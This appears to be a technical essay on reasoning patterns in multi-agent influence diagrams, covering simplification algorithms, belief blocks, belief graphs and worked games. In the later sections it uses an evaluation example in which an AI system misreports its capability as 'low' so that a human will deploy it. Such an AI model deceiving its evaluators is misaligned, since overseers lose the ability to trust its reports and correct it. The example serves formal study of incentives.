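Step 4, which comes from Koller and Milch, instead starts with all the information edges switched off and restores an edge only when the agent turns out to need it. If two edges are useful only because of each other, both are deleted. The pseudocode mistakenly records a change whenever it finds a useful edge, even one it has already restored. As printed, it would run forever on any game with a useful information edge, so an implementation should record a change only when it newly restores an edge, and report a deletion only when it actually deletes one.

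The steps have to repeat because deleting one edge can break a pattern elsewhere. When an agent stops responding to something, anyone who hoped to influence that response loses a reason to care. The process must end because it only removes edges, and the diagram has a finite number of them. Antos and Pfeffer also argue that deleting an edge can never create a pattern, so the final diagram doesn't depend on the order of the tests.

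Replacing a decision with a random choice does not harm the agent who made it, because all the options were worth the same to that agent. Therefore, any equilibrium of the simplified game, together with random choices at the removed decisions, is an equilibrium of the original game.

### A run by hand

The full card game has a third player, Carol, who also sees the card. She predicts what Bob will guess and wins $10 if she is right. Bob sees both her prediction and Ann's message before he guesses.

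The card is K, Ann's message is M, Carol's prediction is P and Bob's guess is G. The payoffs for Ann, Bob and Carol are A, B and C. The information edges are K → M, K → P, M → G and P → G. The edges into the payoffs are G → A, K → B, G → B, P → C and G → C.

In the first round's pattern check, Bob's guess has direct effect through G → B, and Carol's prediction has it through P → C. Ann's message has neither direct effect nor manipulation, for the same reasons as in the two-player game. But it passes the test for signaling, because Bob sees the message, his guess affects her payoff, and M ← K → B connects the message to his payoff. Ann now also has a possible stake in the card through K → P → G → A, because the card may affect Carol's prediction, which may affect Bob's guess. No decision is removed yet.

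**First round, edges.** With all four information edges switched off, the algorithm looks for a reason to restore each one.

- K → M: nothing connects the card to Ann's payoff except K → B ← G → A, which is blocked at the collider B.
- K → P: the only connection to Carol's payoff is K → B ← G → C, which is blocked at the same place.
- M → G: the message no longer depends on the card, so it is of no use to Bob.
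- P → G: neither does Carol's prediction, so he can ignore that too.

All four edges go.

In the second round, Ann's message is no longer connected to anything. It has none of the four patterns, so the algorithm replaces it with a random choice. The remaining decisions still have direct effect, and no information edges are left to delete.

**Third round.** Nothing changes, and the algorithm stops.

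In their account of this example, Antos and Pfeffer remove Ann's decision in the first round, arguing that the card doesn't affect her payoff. Under their path conditions, however, her decision isn't removed until the second round, because of the route through Carol. The simplified game is the same either way.

The remaining game is easy to solve. Bob guesses with no information and wins a third of the time, and Carol predicts his guess. But the original game also has an equilibrium in which Carol always names the true card and Bob always copies her, so both win $10 every time. Carol would win whatever she said, so the card doesn't affect her payoff, and her truthfulness violates the restriction. The algorithm discards this equilibrium, and Bob's expected winnings fall from $10 to about $3.33.

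### Running time and savings

The worst-case running time is O(D²N²E), where D is the number of decisions, N the number of nodes and E the number of edges. The path tests use at most about DN different sets of observations. For each set and each of the N nodes, checking whether the set blocks a path at that node takes time proportional to E, so one round takes about DN²E if the program stores and reuses the results. There are at most about D rounds, because the process ends after two consecutive rounds that remove no decision.

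That takes little time compared with finding an equilibrium, which no known method can do in polynomial time for all games. In the card game, Koller and Milch's method of splitting a game by strategic relevance cannot divide the problem, so a solver has to expand the whole game into one tree. The tree branches three ways for the card and for each player's choice, which gives 3⁴ = 81 leaves. With n players in Carol's position, it has 3ⁿ⁺³ leaves. After simplification, there are n + 1 separate trees with 9 leaves each. For ten such players, this replaces a tree of 1,594,323 leaves with eleven trees that have 99 leaves in total.

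The card game suits the algorithm unusually well because almost nothing in it gives players a reason to pay attention to each other. In a game where every decision has a pattern and every observation is useful, the algorithm deletes nothing. Antos and Pfeffer offer no estimate for typical games, partly because a typical game is hard to define. Antos (2012), in *Deploying Affect-Inspired Mechanisms to Enhance Agent Decision-Making and Communication*, claims faster computation only for "certain classes of games".

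### Listing the patterns

The program can list every pattern for each decision if it doesn't stop at the first. In the two-round employment game, one result is that the principal's first offer can signal the agent's current reputation. The principal knows whether that reputation is low, medium or high, and it changes most easily when it is medium. An agent who thinks it is low may think hard work is futile, and one who thinks it is high may see less need for effort. So if it is medium, the principal wants the agent to know. Antos and Pfeffer supplied this explanation themselves, since the algorithm finds the paths but a person has to interpret them.

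*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) introduced a free Python library that can find the reasoning patterns in a MAID. It also computes Nash equilibria, so a user who has the payoffs can check whether a possible reason is profitable. The current release, 0.8.2, requires Python 3.8 or later, and the Causal Incentives project's documentation for *PyCID* still lists reasoning patterns as a feature. Development seems to have stalled, however. The *pycid* entry in the software index Ecosyste.ms, updated in August 2025, dates the last code change to September 2023 and lists 14 open issues.

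### An experiment with advice

Antos and Pfeffer also wanted to know whether the patterns could help people play better. They gave players arguments for and against an action and left the decision to them, instead of recommending an equilibrium strategy, because a game may have many equilibria and the other players may not follow any of them. People may also resist being told what to do. In an earlier experiment by Cason and Sharma, subjects were reluctant to follow recommended strategies even when they knew what the program had recommended to their opponent.

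Their 2009 experiment used a repeated game between a principal and an agent on a board of 5 × 5 colored squares. The agent starts in one corner and the goal is in the opposite corner, eight steps away. In each round, each player receives five colored chips that the other cannot see. The principal can give any of its chips to the agent, who then moves, using up one chip that matches the square's color for each step. After each round, the game ends with probability 0.1.

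The agent is either a goal-lover or a chip-lover, with equal probability, and keeps the same type throughout the game. The principal doesn't know which. Everyone knows how the scores work:

- The principal gets 50 points for each chip kept and 65 for each step the agent gains toward the goal.
- A goal-lover gets 20 points for each step gained and another 250 for reaching the goal.
- A chip-lover gets 20 points for each chip left at the end of the round.

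The principal therefore gains a net 15 from a chip that gets the agent one step closer and loses 50 from a chip that the agent keeps.

Antos and Pfeffer ran the 2008 algorithm on the first four rounds. Both players' decisions have direct effect. The principal can manipulate the agent by providing chips, because chips change how far a goal-lover can go. The agent's move signals its type to the principal, who sees the move before the next transfer. The principal can also use a transfer to find out the agent's type, which is revealing-denying with the principal in both roles.

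Players with access to advice could propose a particular transfer or move, and the program would report its likely effects on their score but not which action was best. A principal learned how many points the transfer would use, how many it could be expected to bring through the agent's move, and how many more it might bring in the next round by revealing the agent's type. An agent learned how many points the move would score immediately and how many more it might add in the next round by changing the principal's beliefs.

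To calculate these figures, the program had to assume something about how people play. It assumed that players look only at the current round and choose action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λπ(a)) / Σ over a′ of exp(λπ(a′)),

where π(a) is the expected score from a. If λ is 0, choices are random, and as λ grows, the best action becomes almost certain. Antos and Pfeffer set λ to 0.5 because that fitted a trial run well. Allowing for imperfect choices stops the program from treating one small step as proof that the agent is a goal-lover.

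Eighteen people took part, ten in one session and eight in another, and half the people in each session had access to the advice. They changed partners and roles between games. To compare people who had played different roles, Antos and Pfeffer divided each person's average score in a role by the average score of everyone who played that role, then averaged the results across roles. The group with advice scored 1.19 and the group without it 0.87. The 37% difference was statistically significant at the 1% level.

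The raw scores are less uniform:

| Player has advice | Opponent has advice | Principal | Goal-lover | Chip-lover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 297.5 | 20.5 | 130 |
| Yes | No | 605 | 60.5 | 150 |
| No | Yes | 297.5 | 140 | 100 |
| No | No | 295 | 60 | 130 |

Principals with advice whose agents had none gained the most, scoring about twice as much as principals in any other pairing. Chip-lovers with advice gained 20 or 30 points. Goal-lovers gained almost nothing from advice when the principal had none. When the principal had advice, goal-lovers with advice scored 20.5, far below the 140 scored by goal-lovers without it.

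Antos and Pfeffer conclude that a player is always better off with the advice, whether or not the opponent has it. They point out that people without advice scored 11% higher against others without it than against people who had it. But the conclusion doesn't fit the scores for goal-lovers. Each group had only nine people, spread over three roles, so a few unusual games could account for much of the difference between scores in the table. The scores are also not independent, since the subjects played one another.

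It is also unclear which part of the advice helped. Antos and Pfeffer tried to rule out some side effects by using a plain text window and giving everyone the same two-minute limit. But whenever a principal asked for advice, the program also reported the current probability that the agent was a goal-lover. Estimating this probability from past moves is one of the hardest parts of the game, and the principals without advice had to do it themselves. A comparison group that received only this probability would have shown how much the arguments added.

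## Blocks and the belief graph

The players on the board of colored squares had private information, but they agreed about the game, so a single MAID could represent it, with the agent's type as a chance node. If the principal had instead put the chance of a goal-lover at 0.9, while the agent assumed that the principal would put it at 0.5, no single MAID could have represented both of their views of the game.

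Antos and Pfeffer proposed a representation for such cases in *Representing Bayesian Games Without a Common Prior* (2010). The modeler writes down several complete games and specifies, for each one, which games the agents think the others have in mind.

### What a block contains

A block b has two parts. One is a model m(b), which is a complete game, such as a MAID with all its probabilities and payoffs. The other is a set of beliefs about which block each agent is using. For every ordered pair of different agents i and j, the block contains a distribution p^b_ij, where

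p^b_ij(b′) = the probability that agent i, when using block b, gives to agent j using block b′.

Each of the n agents has beliefs about the other n − 1, so a block contains n(n − 1) distributions, or two for two agents and six for three.

For example, Ann and Bob each run a market stall and have to stock either umbrellas or ice cream before seeing the weather. Umbrellas sell only if it rains, and ice cream only if it stays dry. A stall earns 10 if it alone has the right goods, 5 if both stalls have them, and nothing if it has the wrong goods. Ann thinks the probability of rain is 0.8, and Bob thinks it is 0.3. The modeler needs two blocks, Wet and Dry, whose models differ only in the probability of rain.

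If Ann and Bob know each other's estimates, then p^Wet_AB(Dry) = 1 and p^Dry_BA(Wet) = 1. The other two distributions cover Bob using Wet and Ann using Dry, which neither of them thinks possible. The definition requires these distributions too, because a block contains the beliefs that each agent would have if that agent used it.

An agent is always certain of the model in its own block. If Ann couldn't decide between 0.8 and 0.3, her model would represent that uncertainty as a chance node that determines which figure is right.

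### From blocks to types

An agent together with its block is a type in Harsanyi's sense, because the pair fixes the agent's beliefs at every level. To translate blocks into Manea's form of a Bayesian game, let the unknown parameter θ range over the models. The belief of agent i in block b is then

pᵢ(θ, b₋ᵢ | b) = 1[θ = m(b)] × ∏ p^b_ij(b_j),

where b₋ᵢ lists the other agents' blocks and the product runs over every agent j other than i. The first factor is 1 if θ is the model in the agent's own block and 0 otherwise.

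The product form treats an agent's beliefs about the other agents as independent, so it needs fewer numbers to specify them. With five agents and four blocks, a type needs 4 × 3 = 12 numbers for its beliefs about the others, while an unrestricted joint distribution would need 4⁴ − 1 = 255. But as *The Structure of Signals* (2012) points out, types in a Bayesian game can in general depend on each other in any way. The product form excludes most of these possibilities.

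An example that Antos and Pfeffer used a year later shows the difficulty. An intelligence agency knows that either none or exactly two of its members are confederates of the enemy. Suppose a loyal member has three colleagues and gives each pair of them a probability of 0.1 of being the confederates, which leaves 0.7 for there being none. Each colleague is then a confederate with probability 0.2. If confederates use a different block from loyal members, the product form gives a 0.8³ = 0.512 chance of no confederates and a 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.384 chance of exactly one, which the member knows to be impossible. Changing the separate probabilities wouldn't fix this, because they can rule out both exactly one confederate and exactly three only if the member is certain either that there are none or which two they are.

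The formula also makes the others' blocks independent of chance events in the agent's own model. This can change the agent's decision, as in an example of Manea's that amounts to a bet on a coin. Neither player sees the coin. The first player can take a safe 0.6 or bet, and the bet pays 1 if the second player chooses left after heads or right after tails. The second player gets nothing either way. In one version of the game, the second player has two types, and one type of the first player believes that the second player's type matches the coin with probability 2/3. If the type that matches heads chooses left and the other chooses right, the bet is worth 2/3 and the first player takes it. With blocks, the second player's choice is independent of the coin, so the bet is worth 1/2 and the first player refuses it.

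A modeler can recover both kinds of correlation by adding chance nodes to the model. One node can choose a pair of confederates or none, with information edges through which each member learns only their own role. Another can give the second player a hint about the coin. Blocks may still differ in the probabilities at these nodes. By contrast, *Bayesian Action-Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) proposes a format that can represent any Bayesian game. The format is compact when types are independent but does not require independence.

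### Why not restore a common prior?

Roger Myerson showed that one can convert any finite game with inconsistent beliefs into one with consistent beliefs and the same expected utilities. Suppose one of Ann's types assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two of Bob's types. The modeler can change both probabilities to 0.5 by multiplying Ann's payoffs by 1.6 against the first type and by 0.4 against the second. Since 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, each of her options has the same expected utility as before.

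*Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014), which presents another formalism for agents with different models of a game, objects that the converted game has fundamentally different beliefs and utilities from the original. The objection is especially strong for an analysis of reasoning patterns, because the conversion preserves the equilibria but may change the reasons behind them. In the converted game, Ann's payoff depends on Bob's type even if nothing about his type affected her in the original, so the new diagram has edges that correspond to nothing in the situation.

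### Strategies and equilibrium

In this setting, a strategy profile σ contains a set of decision rules for every agent in every block. The rules σᵢᵇ are what agent i would do if it used block b. To evaluate them, the agent works inside its own model and averages over the blocks that the others may be using:

EUᵢᵇ(σ) = Σ over b₋ᵢ of [∏ p^b_ij(b_j)] × Uᵢ(σᵢᵇ, the others' rules in the blocks b₋ᵢ; m(b)).

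Here Uᵢ( · ; m(b)) is agent i's expected payoff in the game m(b) when the agents follow those rules. Bob's rules come from his block, but Ann calculates their consequences with her own probabilities and payoffs, so her model must contain his options and the things he responds to.

The profile is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every block b, agent i cannot raise EUᵢᵇ by changing its rules in b while all other rules stay fixed. Manea describes an equivalent test, in which each type is a separate player and the profile must be a Nash equilibrium among these players. With two agents and three blocks, there are six players.

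If there are finitely many blocks and options, and agents remember what they knew and did, such an equilibrium exists with or without a common prior. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2025) proves existence for a much wider class of games. The proof requires a single distribution that makes the payoff parameters and the players' types all independent and gives positive probability to every event that any player thinks possible. Any finite set of types meets this condition. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because Friedenberg and Meier constructed a game with finitely many actions that has no Bayesian equilibrium when its types include every possible hierarchy of beliefs.

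### Equilibrium from each agent's point of view

At the market, Ann does best to stock umbrellas whatever Bob does. She expects umbrellas to earn her 8 if Bob sells ice cream and 4 if he sells umbrellas, while ice cream would earn her 1 and 2 in those cases. Bob does best to stock ice cream whatever Ann does. He expects ice cream to earn him 7 if Ann sells umbrellas and 3.5 if she sells ice cream, while umbrellas would earn him 1.5 and 3. So in equilibrium Ann sells umbrellas and Bob sells ice cream.

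Each of them thinks the other is making a mistake. Ann estimates that Bob's ice cream will bring him only 0.2 × 10 = 2, and that he could get 4 by switching to umbrellas. Bob estimates that Ann will get 0.3 × 10 = 3, and that she could get 3.5 by switching to ice cream. The equilibrium is therefore subjective, because each agent believes that only its own utility is at its maximum and that the other is using a wrong probability. Ann expects 8 and Bob expects 7, a total of 15, although two stalls with different goods always earn exactly 10 between them.

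Still, Ann and Bob agree about what the equilibrium is, because each knows the other's estimate. If the estimates are instead private and each assumes that the other shares theirs, all four distributions give probability 1 to the agent's own block. Ann then finds only one equilibrium, in which both stock umbrellas and she expects to get 4. Bob also finds only one, in which both stock ice cream and he expects to get 3.5. As a result, she stocks umbrellas and he stocks ice cream, a combination that neither considers an equilibrium.

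An analyst who has both blocks can compute the full profile, in which either agent chooses umbrellas in Wet and ice cream in Dry. Neither Ann nor Bob could do this, since neither thinks that the other's block is in use. An analyst can therefore use such an equilibrium to predict behavior, although the agents could not have agreed on it or even described it.

### Drawing the beliefs as a graph

The belief graph has one node for each block. An edge labelled i.j runs from b to b′ whenever p^b_ij(b′) is above zero, that is, whenever agent i in block b thinks that agent j may be using b′. If Ann and Bob know each other's estimates, the graph has an edge A.B from Wet to Dry and an edge B.A from Dry to Wet, plus whatever edges the two unused distributions add.

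A path through this graph represents a belief about a belief only if each label starts with the agent that ends the previous one. For example, an edge i.j can be followed by j.k. The edge i.j leads to what agent j believes in block b′, so only j's beliefs can continue the path. An edge i.k out of b′ instead describes what agent i would believe if i were using b′.

An edge may also lead from a block back to itself, which means that agent i thinks agent j may be using the same block. If every edge from a block leads back to it, a path that enters the block can never leave, so everyone who uses the block takes its model to be common knowledge. The block representation therefore includes the ordinary MAID as a special case.

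Take two agents, 1 and 2, and three blocks, X, Y and Z. There are two distributions per block:

| Block | Agent 1's beliefs about agent 2 | Agent 2's beliefs about agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X | X with probability 0.3, Y with 0.7 | X with probability 1 |
| Y | Z with probability 1 | X with probability 1 |
| Z | Z with probability 1 | Z with probability 1 |

These beliefs produce seven edges:

- X has two self-edges, 1.2 and 2.1, and an edge 1.2 to Y.
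- Y has an edge 1.2 to Z and an edge 2.1 to X.
- Z has two self-edges, 1.2 and 2.1.

Which of these matter to agent 1 in block X? Write (X, 1) for that agent in that block. A pair is reachable from (X, 1) if some path whose labels chain, starting with agent 1's beliefs in X, leads to it. Agent 1 thinks that agent 2 may be using X or Y, so (X, 2) and (Y, 2) are reachable. Agent 2 is certain in both of those blocks that agent 1 is using X, which leads back to (X, 1). Nothing new follows from there, so the search is over. The reachable set is

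{(X, 1), (X, 2), (Y, 2)}.

Arrows run from block X to block Y and from Y to block Z, but both have the label 1.2, so they don't chain. Agent 1 in X can therefore ignore Z and has to work out three sets of decision rules instead of six. Y matters to agent 1 only for what agent 2 would do in it.

From (Y, 1), by contrast, only (Z, 2) and (Z, 1) are reachable. Agent 1 in Y uses Y but is sure that agent 2 believes Z is common knowledge, like a card player who knows that the opponent has unknowingly misread the rules. Each reachable set therefore belongs to a particular agent in a block, and two agents who share a model sometimes have no reachable pair in common.

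### What the edges reveal about a common prior

Antos and Pfeffer note that the graph may be fully or sparsely connected, depending on whether there is a common prior. If a prior gives every combination of blocks a positive probability, every agent in every block thinks the others may be using any block, so the graph has every possible edge.

A prior that excludes some combinations allows a sparser graph, but every edge i.j from b to b′ still needs an edge j.i from b′ to b. If agent i in b thinks that agent j may be using b′, the prior must give that combination a positive probability, so agent j in b′ must think that i may be using b. In the example, the edge 1.2 from X to Y has a matching edge 2.1 back, but the edge 1.2 from Y to Z doesn't, because agent 2 in Z is certain that agent 1 uses Z, so no common prior could produce these beliefs.

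The test can rule out a common prior but cannot establish one. When Ann and Bob know each other's estimates, the edges between Wet and Dry match, but Ann and Bob have no common prior because they disagree about rain. Even if all the models agreed, the probabilities on matching edges could conflict.

### How an endless hierarchy becomes a finite search

To choose well, Ann may need to consider what Bob believes, what he believes she believes, and so on without end. With two agents and three blocks, there can be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different chains of these beliefs at the tenth level. But what can come next in a chain depends only on the agent and block it has reached, and there are six such pairs.

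There are at most n × |B| pairs, where |B| is the number of blocks. A program can therefore start with one pair, add every pair that a single edge leads to, and repeat this for each new pair until no new pairs appear, without processing any pair twice. At worst it looks at all n(n − 1)|B|² probabilities in the blocks, or 18 in the example. Antos (2011), in *Human Factors in Computer Decision-Making*, describes the representation as concise and says that it allows reasoning patterns to be found in polynomial time.

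The reachable set has a counterpart in standard theory, a player's minimal belief subspace, which represents the player's mental model of the situation. Maschler, Solan and Zamir define it in *Games with incomplete information*, and they too take the players' beliefs as given instead of deriving them from a common prior.

Neither version can represent an agent's doubts about whether the others will choose well, because equilibrium requires every agent in every block to maximize its expected utility. *Uncommon Belief in Rationality* (2024) represents such doubts with a directed graph whose paths show who believes whom to be rational. The graph leaves out irrational agents because the paper assumes that they act arbitrarily and hold no such beliefs. A modeler using blocks can only imitate these doubts, for instance by giving an agent payoffs that make an otherwise poor choice worthwhile.

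The search also requires finitely many blocks. In Ariel Rubinstein's email game, included in Manea's notes, two players decide whether to commit to a joint project. A player gets 0 for staying out, θ if both commit, and θ − 1 for committing alone. θ is 2/5 or −2/5 with equal probability, and only the first player learns which. If it is 2/5, the first player emails the second, and the two then confirm each other's messages until one is lost. Each message is lost with probability 1/2. Every further message creates a new type, so a search through the types would never end.

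Distant types also matter. Even when θ is 2/5, committing is worthwhile only if the other player commits with probability at least 3/5. A first player who learns that θ is −2/5 stays out. A second player who has received no email assigns probability 2/3 to θ being −2/5, and so stays out as well. A first player who has sent one email and had no reply thinks with probability 2/3 that it was lost, in which case the second player stays out, so the first player does too. The same reasoning applies after every later message, so nobody ever commits. If it were common knowledge that θ was 2/5, committing together would be an equilibrium and give each player 2/5.

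Sákovics (2001), in *Games of Incomplete Information Without Common Knowledge Priors*, instead ends the hierarchy by assuming that boundedly rational players use only finitely many layers of belief. In one version, each player thinks the opponent's hierarchy is one layer shorter than their own. This may be more realistic, but it can change the prediction. For example, after many emails, a player who considered only the first few layers would find nothing in them to rule out committing. A search of the belief graph covers every layer if the modeler can describe the situation with finitely many blocks.

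## What it means to believe an edge that runs through several blocks

A game with several blocks has several MAIDs, and an edge may appear in one but not another. A path from Ann's decision to her payoff may also run through one of Bob's decisions, which he makes using a different diagram. An analyst has to decide which edges count before working out whether Ann has a reason to care about her decision.

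Antos and Pfeffer write in their published abstract that the edges between blocks represent dependencies according to the agents' beliefs. They leave the definitions of the extended patterns to a longer technical report. The definition below is a reconstruction from the published account of blocks.

### Three claims about one edge

"There is an edge from X to Y" can mean that the edge exists in the modeler's game, that agent i believes it exists, or that i believes that j believes it exists. In the evaluation example from Foxabbott and colleagues, the human can see the AI system's capability, so the modeler's game has an edge from capability to the human's decision. The system believes that there is no such edge and that the human believes this too. The human believes that the edge exists and knows that the system believes otherwise.

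The modeler predicts what will happen from the real edges and the rules that the agents actually follow, but needs an agent's beliefs to find that agent's reasons. A highly capable system has a reason to report "low" only in the game it believes it is playing. Its beliefs about what the human believes also matter, because it uses them to predict how the human will respond.

The modeler can also be wrong. Foxabbott and colleagues mark one model as objective but note that it can equally represent an outside modeler's own beliefs.

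### Whose model counts

Take agent i in block b, and an edge X → Y. Which model to check depends on what kind of node Y is:

- If Y is a chance node, a utility node or one of i's own decisions, i believes in the edge if i's own model, m(b), contains it.
- If Y is a decision of another agent j, the edge has to be in the model of a block that i thinks j is using.

This follows because, when computing expected utility, i takes j's rules from j's block and everything else from its own model. Agent j's beliefs about the consequences matter to i only because they affect what j chooses. As in an ordinary MAID, j must also have a reason to respond, and j's block determines whether it does.

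A baseball example in *Networks of Influence Diagrams* shows the two models at work in one calculation. Alice can tell a runner to steal a base, which means running for it during a pitch. Bob, who manages the other team, can order a pitch-out, a deliberately wide pitch that makes it easier to get the runner out. Bob is sure that the runner is slow, but he gives a probability of 0.8 to Alice using a block in which the runner is fast. The chances of the runner being out are as follows:

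| Runner | With a pitch-out | Without a pitch-out |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Slow | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Suppose Alice's team is leading. If the runner is safe, the steal is worth 110 to her. If the runner is out, she loses 60 after a pitch-out and 80 otherwise. Bob's payoff is always the negative of hers. With a fast runner, Alice does best to steal whether or not Bob pitches out, so Bob uses that choice from her block. He then calculates her expected payoff from stealing with his own probabilities for a slow runner, which is 0.2 × 110 − 0.8 × 60 = −26 with a pitch-out and 0.4 × 110 − 0.6 × 80 = −4 without one.

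If Alice also thinks the runner is slow, she won't steal, and a pitch-out then costs Bob 10. He therefore expects 0.8 × 26 − 0.2 × 10 = 18.8 from ordering a pitch-out and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 from not ordering one. If he had mistakenly used the chances from Alice's block too, he would have expected to lose 35.6 even with a pitch-out. (The published solution has Bob not ordering the pitch-out, which contradicts the payoffs printed in the same paper.)

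### The relay game

Ann wants Carol to visit, but Carol needs the gate code and Ann can't contact her. Ann can message the code to Bob, who can forward it to Carol. Carol then decides whether to come.

- Ann gets 10 if Carol visits, and sending the message costs her 1.
- Bob gets 3 if Carol visits, and forwarding the message costs him 1.
- Carol gets 3 from a visit with the code, −1 from a visit without it and 0 from staying at home.

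Let M be Ann's decision whether to send the message, F Bob's decision whether to forward it, and V Carol's decision whether to visit. If Ann sends nothing, Bob has nothing to forward, but a MAID still gives him the same options. The modeler can rule out forwarding in that case by subtracting 100 from his utility if he does it.

Two of the blocks, Read and Unread, differ on whether Carol reads her messages. In Read she does, so the model contains the edge F → V. In Unread she doesn't, so the edge is missing and she never has the code. Anyone using either of these blocks is sure that everybody else is using it too. In Read, Bob forwards the code because that gives him a utility of 3 − 1 = 2 instead of 0, and Carol visits if she gets it. In Unread, forwarding would lower Bob's utility by 1 and achieve nothing, so he doesn't do it, and Carol stays at home.

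Ann uses a third block, Mixed. She gives 0.8 to Bob using Read and 0.2 to him using Unread. For Carol, her probabilities are 0.3 for Read and 0.7 for Unread. Her own model includes the edge F → V, since a forwarded message would arrive on Carol's phone, but a Carol who is using Unread never looks at it. If Ann sends the code, there are four possibilities:

| Bob's block | Carol's block | Probability | Result |
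|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Read | 0.24 | Bob forwards the code and Carol visits |
| Read | Unread | 0.56 | Bob forwards the code but Carol doesn't read it |
| Unread | Read | 0.06 | Carol would read the code but Bob doesn't forward it |
| Unread | Unread | 0.14 | Bob doesn't forward the code and Carol wouldn't read it |

The message therefore takes effect with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Ann expects 0.24 × 10 − 1 = 1.4 from sending it and 0 from not sending it, so she sends it.

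The edge from Bob to Carol enters this calculation twice. Before he decides whether to forward the message, Bob has to judge whether Carol will read it. Ann then has to judge for herself whether Carol will respond. Bob forwards the code because he is certain Carol will read it, but his certainty doesn't make her more likely to do so.

Either judgment alone can break the path. If Ann were sure that Bob was using Unread, she would expect the message to stop with him, even if she were sure that Carol reads everything she gets. All three would then miss a visit that would have left Ann with 9, Bob with 2 and Carol with 3. If Ann were sure that Carol never reads her messages, it wouldn't help that Bob was certain to forward the code.

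Ann would go wrong if she used one person's belief for both judgments. If she assumed that Bob shared her estimate of 0.3, forwarding would be worth 0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.1 to him, so she would expect him not to do it and wouldn't send the code. If she were instead as certain as Bob is when he uses Read, she would put the chance of a visit at 0.8 and expect 7 from sending the code.

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.3 is correct only because blocks treat Ann's beliefs about Bob and Carol as independent. If Bob is Carol's neighbor and knows her habits, he may use Read whenever she does, which would raise the probability of a visit to 0.3. If he is wrong about her as often as Ann's two estimates allow, the probability falls to 0.1. Sending the code would be worth 2 to Ann in the first case and 0 in the second. To represent either case, the modeler would have to add a chance node that links Bob's behavior to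 Carol's.

Longer relays require more judgments. If Carol had to forward the code to Dave, the question whether Dave reads his messages would arise four times. Ann, Bob and Carol would each have to answer it, Bob and Carol before forwarding the code, and Bob would also have to consider how Carol would answer it. Each additional go-between doubles the number of judgments. But a program that stores its results has to work out Dave's response at most three times, once for each block.

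### How strong the belief has to be

Ann gives probability 0.8 to Bob responding to her message and 0.3 to Carol responding to his. She believes in the path if that only requires giving each edge a positive probability, but not if it requires being certain of each edge. An analyst could also avoid a yes-or-no answer and weight each edge by its probability.

A path condition requires only that the agent give the edge positive probability. *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* showed that, in a single diagram, a pattern guarantees that some choice of numbers makes the agent care about the decision. A possible edge can be enough for that. This reading also matches the belief graph, which has an edge to every block that an agent thinks another agent may be using.

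A test that required certainty would miss real reasons. Suppose sending the message is free, so Ann's only reason to care about it is its effect through Bob and Carol. She expects 0.24 × 10 = 2.4 from sending it. Neither edge is certain, so the test would find no path. The simplification algorithm from Antos and Pfeffer would then replace her decision with a random choice, reducing her expected payoff to 1.2.

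The claim that an agent has no reason to care therefore requires the agent to be certain that the path is broken. Ann must give zero probability to every combination of blocks in which her message gets through, so doubting that Carol reads her messages isn't enough.

The same standard applies to Bob. In Unread, he has no reason to respond to Ann's message because he is certain that Carol won't read it. If he gave her a 0.1 chance of reading it, forwarding the code would be worth 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −0.7 to him, so he still wouldn't do it. But he would forward it if the probability were above 1/3. An analyst who had only the diagrams couldn't rule that out and would have to keep the path.

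Certainty that every edge is present supports the different claim that the path exists whichever of the possible blocks the other agents are using. Even then, the agents may have no reason to respond, depending on the numbers.

Deciding what to do requires weights. Antos gives "would player i want to lie to player j?" as a question that the extended patterns can answer without solving the game. The diagrams alone can rule out a reason to lie, but they can't show that lying would benefit player i.

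Under the positive-probability reading, an agent with tiny doubts about everything will have paths almost everywhere, so a modeler may want to drop the least likely ones. If a free message can affect Ann's payoff by at most 10 and gets through with probability 0.001, ignoring it lowers her expected payoff by at most 0.01. That limit assumes that the other agents' rules stay the same, but in Rubinstein's email game, remote doubts change what everybody does.

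### Checking whole paths

The edges on a path must be possible together, not just separately. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob is equally likely to be using either of two blocks. In one, he sees Ann's message but is sure that Carol doesn't read the messages she gets. In the other, he is sure that Carol does read them, but he can't see Ann's message. Every edge the relay needs is in a block that Ann thinks possible, but Bob doesn't respond to her message in either block.

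An analyst therefore has to choose one block for each of the other agents, check the whole path, and then repeat the check for the other combinations. Merging all the possible blocks into one diagram would be quicker, but in this case it would produce a path that doesn't exist.

Merging can also hide a real path, because an extra observation may block the flow of information. In the car game, suppose Ann thinks there is a 0.5 probability that Bob already knows the car's condition. A merged diagram would include his knowledge, which blocks the signaling path, so a demonstration would appear pointless. But if Bob doesn't know the condition, he buys only after a demonstration. The owner of a sound car therefore expects 5 − 1 = 4 with a demonstration and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 without one.

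### When a strategy doesn't fit another block

Ann may be unable to apply a rule from Bob's block in her own model if the two models give him different options or different observations. A standard Bayesian game can't have a mismatch in options, because in Manea's definition each player has one set of actions whatever its type. Blocks may contain quite different MAIDs, so the modeler has to make sure a rule from one block can be used in another.

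An option that exists only in Ann's model causes no trouble. If she thinks Bob could phone Carol, but his block doesn't include this option, she can give it probability 0. The opposite case is harder. Suppose Bob's block includes the option and he intends to phone Carol, but Ann has left it out of her model because she thinks he doesn't have the number. Her model then gives no result for what he is about to do. The modeler can solve this by adding the option "try to phone Carol" to Ann's model, with failure as the result, since that is what she would expect.

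*Networks of Influence Diagrams* requires any decision that one block takes from another to exist in both. In the block it is taken from, it can be a real decision or a chance node with fixed probabilities, which represents an agent who acts automatically. The decision must also have the same options in both blocks, because the method copies actions from one to the other.

Observations can fail to match in the same way. Suppose the AI system in the evaluation example discovers that the human's rule is to deploy it only if its report matches its capability. The system still thinks the human can't see its capability, and it always reports "low". It can't work out what the rule will lead to, because the rule depends on the capability, which the human doesn't observe in the system's model.

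Perhaps the human is relying on a faulty gauge. If the gauge always shows "low", the human always deploys the system, and the system's utility is 1. If the gauge shows "low" or "high" at random, the human deploys the system half the time, and its expected utility is 0. If the gauge were accurate, the human would deploy the system only when its capability was low, and its expected utility would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. In all three cases, the human follows the same rule of deploying the system only when the gauge shows "low".

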